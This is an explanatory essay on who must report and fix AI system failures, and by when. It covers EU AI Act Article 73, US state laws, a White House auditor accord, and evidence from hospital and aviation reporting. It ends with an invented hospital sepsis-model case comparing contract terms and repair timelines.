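Providers will probably have very little to report under the EU AI Act's *Article 73* until at least December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the July amendments postponed most of the duties for those systems. The article's listed start date is 2 August 2026, when the provisions that the amendments did not postpone began to apply (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

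Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate "without delay" after reporting, and that includes corrective action. The authority that receives the report has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a product off the market. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a deadline for mitigation, but it binds the regulator, and the company has no fixed number of days to correct the system. A provider that reports on day 14 and repairs the system on day 200 has met its reporting deadline, though an authority could argue that it had not acted without delay.

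The reporting duty may slow a repair slightly. While investigating, the provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This is a sensible way to preserve evidence, and it should take no longer than a phone call, though a cautious legal department might delay it.

The American state laws apply to far fewer failures. New York's law has a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the payments news site The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In California, a "critical safety incident" covers events such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, or harm on a catastrophic scale. A hiring tool that rejects the wrong applicants would not count. The Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to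 the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could notice that a company leaves known faults open, but yearly audits are too infrequent to speed up most individual repairs.

The White House timetable sets deadlines for an accord that six AI companies signed in September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. By the end of December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and should announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026), in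 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The internal teams could matter more than the auditors, because a company could make such a team responsible for failures that no other department owns. But the published commitment is only to monitor. A team that can see a fault but can't stop a release or switch off a feature would be responsible for failures without the power to act on them, and everyone else might assume the problem was being handled because the team existed.

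### Does blame drive errors underground?

All of these assignments are open to the objection that people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. A fault that nobody reports never reaches an owner, so personal responsibility could lengthen the path to a fix even while it shortens the part that appears in records.

In 1996, Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units, expecting better-run teams to make fewer. Instead, the units with more open and supportive nurse managers had more recorded errors. She argued that their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes, and interviews by a researcher who didn't know the error rates supported this explanation. Eight units is a small sample, but the result suggests that a low count of recorded failures can mean staff are afraid to report them.

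Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own errors. In 2001 parliament passed a law protecting them, and in the first year their reports rose from about 15 to more than 900, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the aviation safety group GAIN. Controllers are unlikely to have made 60 times as many mistakes that year, so many errors had probably gone unreported before. Fear of punishment doesn't fully explain the earlier silence, though, because the new system also invited reports of smaller incidents.

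Staff may leave problems unreported more often because they don't recognize them as reportable than because they are afraid. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the missed cases, staff didn't think of the event as something to report. This problem should be worse with a risk model, because a patient the model failed to flag looks like any other patient who fell ill.

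The Danish law also contains the best reply to the objection. Reporting was mandatory, and a controller who failed to report an error could be fined. One who reported it within 72 hours was safe from punishment, except after an accident, sabotage or drug or alcohol abuse. The same approach works for repairs. An on-call engineer must deal with faults that other people introduced, and nobody takes the call as an accusation. A company or regulator could penalise an owner for leaving a known fault open past its deadline, but not for the fault itself.

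The separation is harder to achieve for AI companies, because much of what they fear is lawsuits from the people they harmed. A regulator can promise not to fine a company that comes forward, but it can't promise that a victim won't sue. American law has shielded certain hospital safety reports from use in most lawsuits since 2005. A similar shield for AI incident reports would probably produce more of them, but it would also make it harder for people such as wrongly rejected applicants to prove a case. Shielding the company's analysis while leaving the dates of report and repair public would limit that difficulty.

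### A hospital's risk model misses patients

In this invented example, a hospital has bought a model that reads patients' records and raises an alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital sees 20 sepsis patients a week, and the model normally catches 16. Then the company that supplies the hospital's records software changes it, and the results of one blood test start to arrive blank. The model treats a blank as a normal result and now catches only 10 patients a week.

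On day 0, a doctor reports three patients the model missed. The hospital's contract with the model's vendor does not assign responsibility for such failures. The help desk finds the software running normally and passes the report to a committee, which writes to the vendor on day 11. A week later, the vendor replies that some misses are within the expected error rate and suggests a lower threshold for alarms. The hospital tries it and gets more alarms, but for the wrong patients. The question does not reach the records company until day 39, and the company needs seven days to repair and test the data feed.

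Under a better contract, the vendor must lead the diagnosis no matter whose component is at fault, and has ten days to identify it. The records company has agreed to open its logs. The hospital's head of clinical software may switch the model off without asking anyone.

| Step | Contract silent on ownership | Contract with an owner, a deadline and a power to switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor receives the report | Day 11 | Day 0 |
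| Wards return to a paper checklist | Never | Day 1 |
| Report reaches the records company | Day 39 | Day 8 |
| Repaired feed goes live | Day 46 | Day 15 |

The faulty model misses six more patients a week than a working one, or about 39 over 46 days. If the paper checklist catches 12 of the 20, the extra misses under the better contract come to about nine. They would have come to about 13 if the hospital had left the model on until day 15, so being able to switch the model off prevents only four of the 30 or so misses that the contract avoids. Getting the report to the right company sooner prevents the rest.

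Switching the model off could even do harm. If the checklist caught only eight patients a week, fewer than the broken model, using it instead would raise the extra misses from 13 to about 17. The person who can switch the model off needs to know how good the alternative is. Using the checklist and the model together might be better than using either alone.

The contract also has to define failure, or the vendor can meet its deadline by repeating that some misses are normal. It could start the vendor's deadline whenever the model catches fewer than 56 of 80 sepsis patients over four weeks. A working model would catch 64 on average and fall below 56 by chance roughly one time in a hundred, whereas the broken one would catch about 40. The hospital must also assign someone to count the patients the model missed.

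A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, and a contract protects only the hospital that signed it. If the same software update blanked the same blood test at other hospitals, the repair on day 15 corrects the error for only one customer, unless the contract also requires the vendor and the records company to tell the others.
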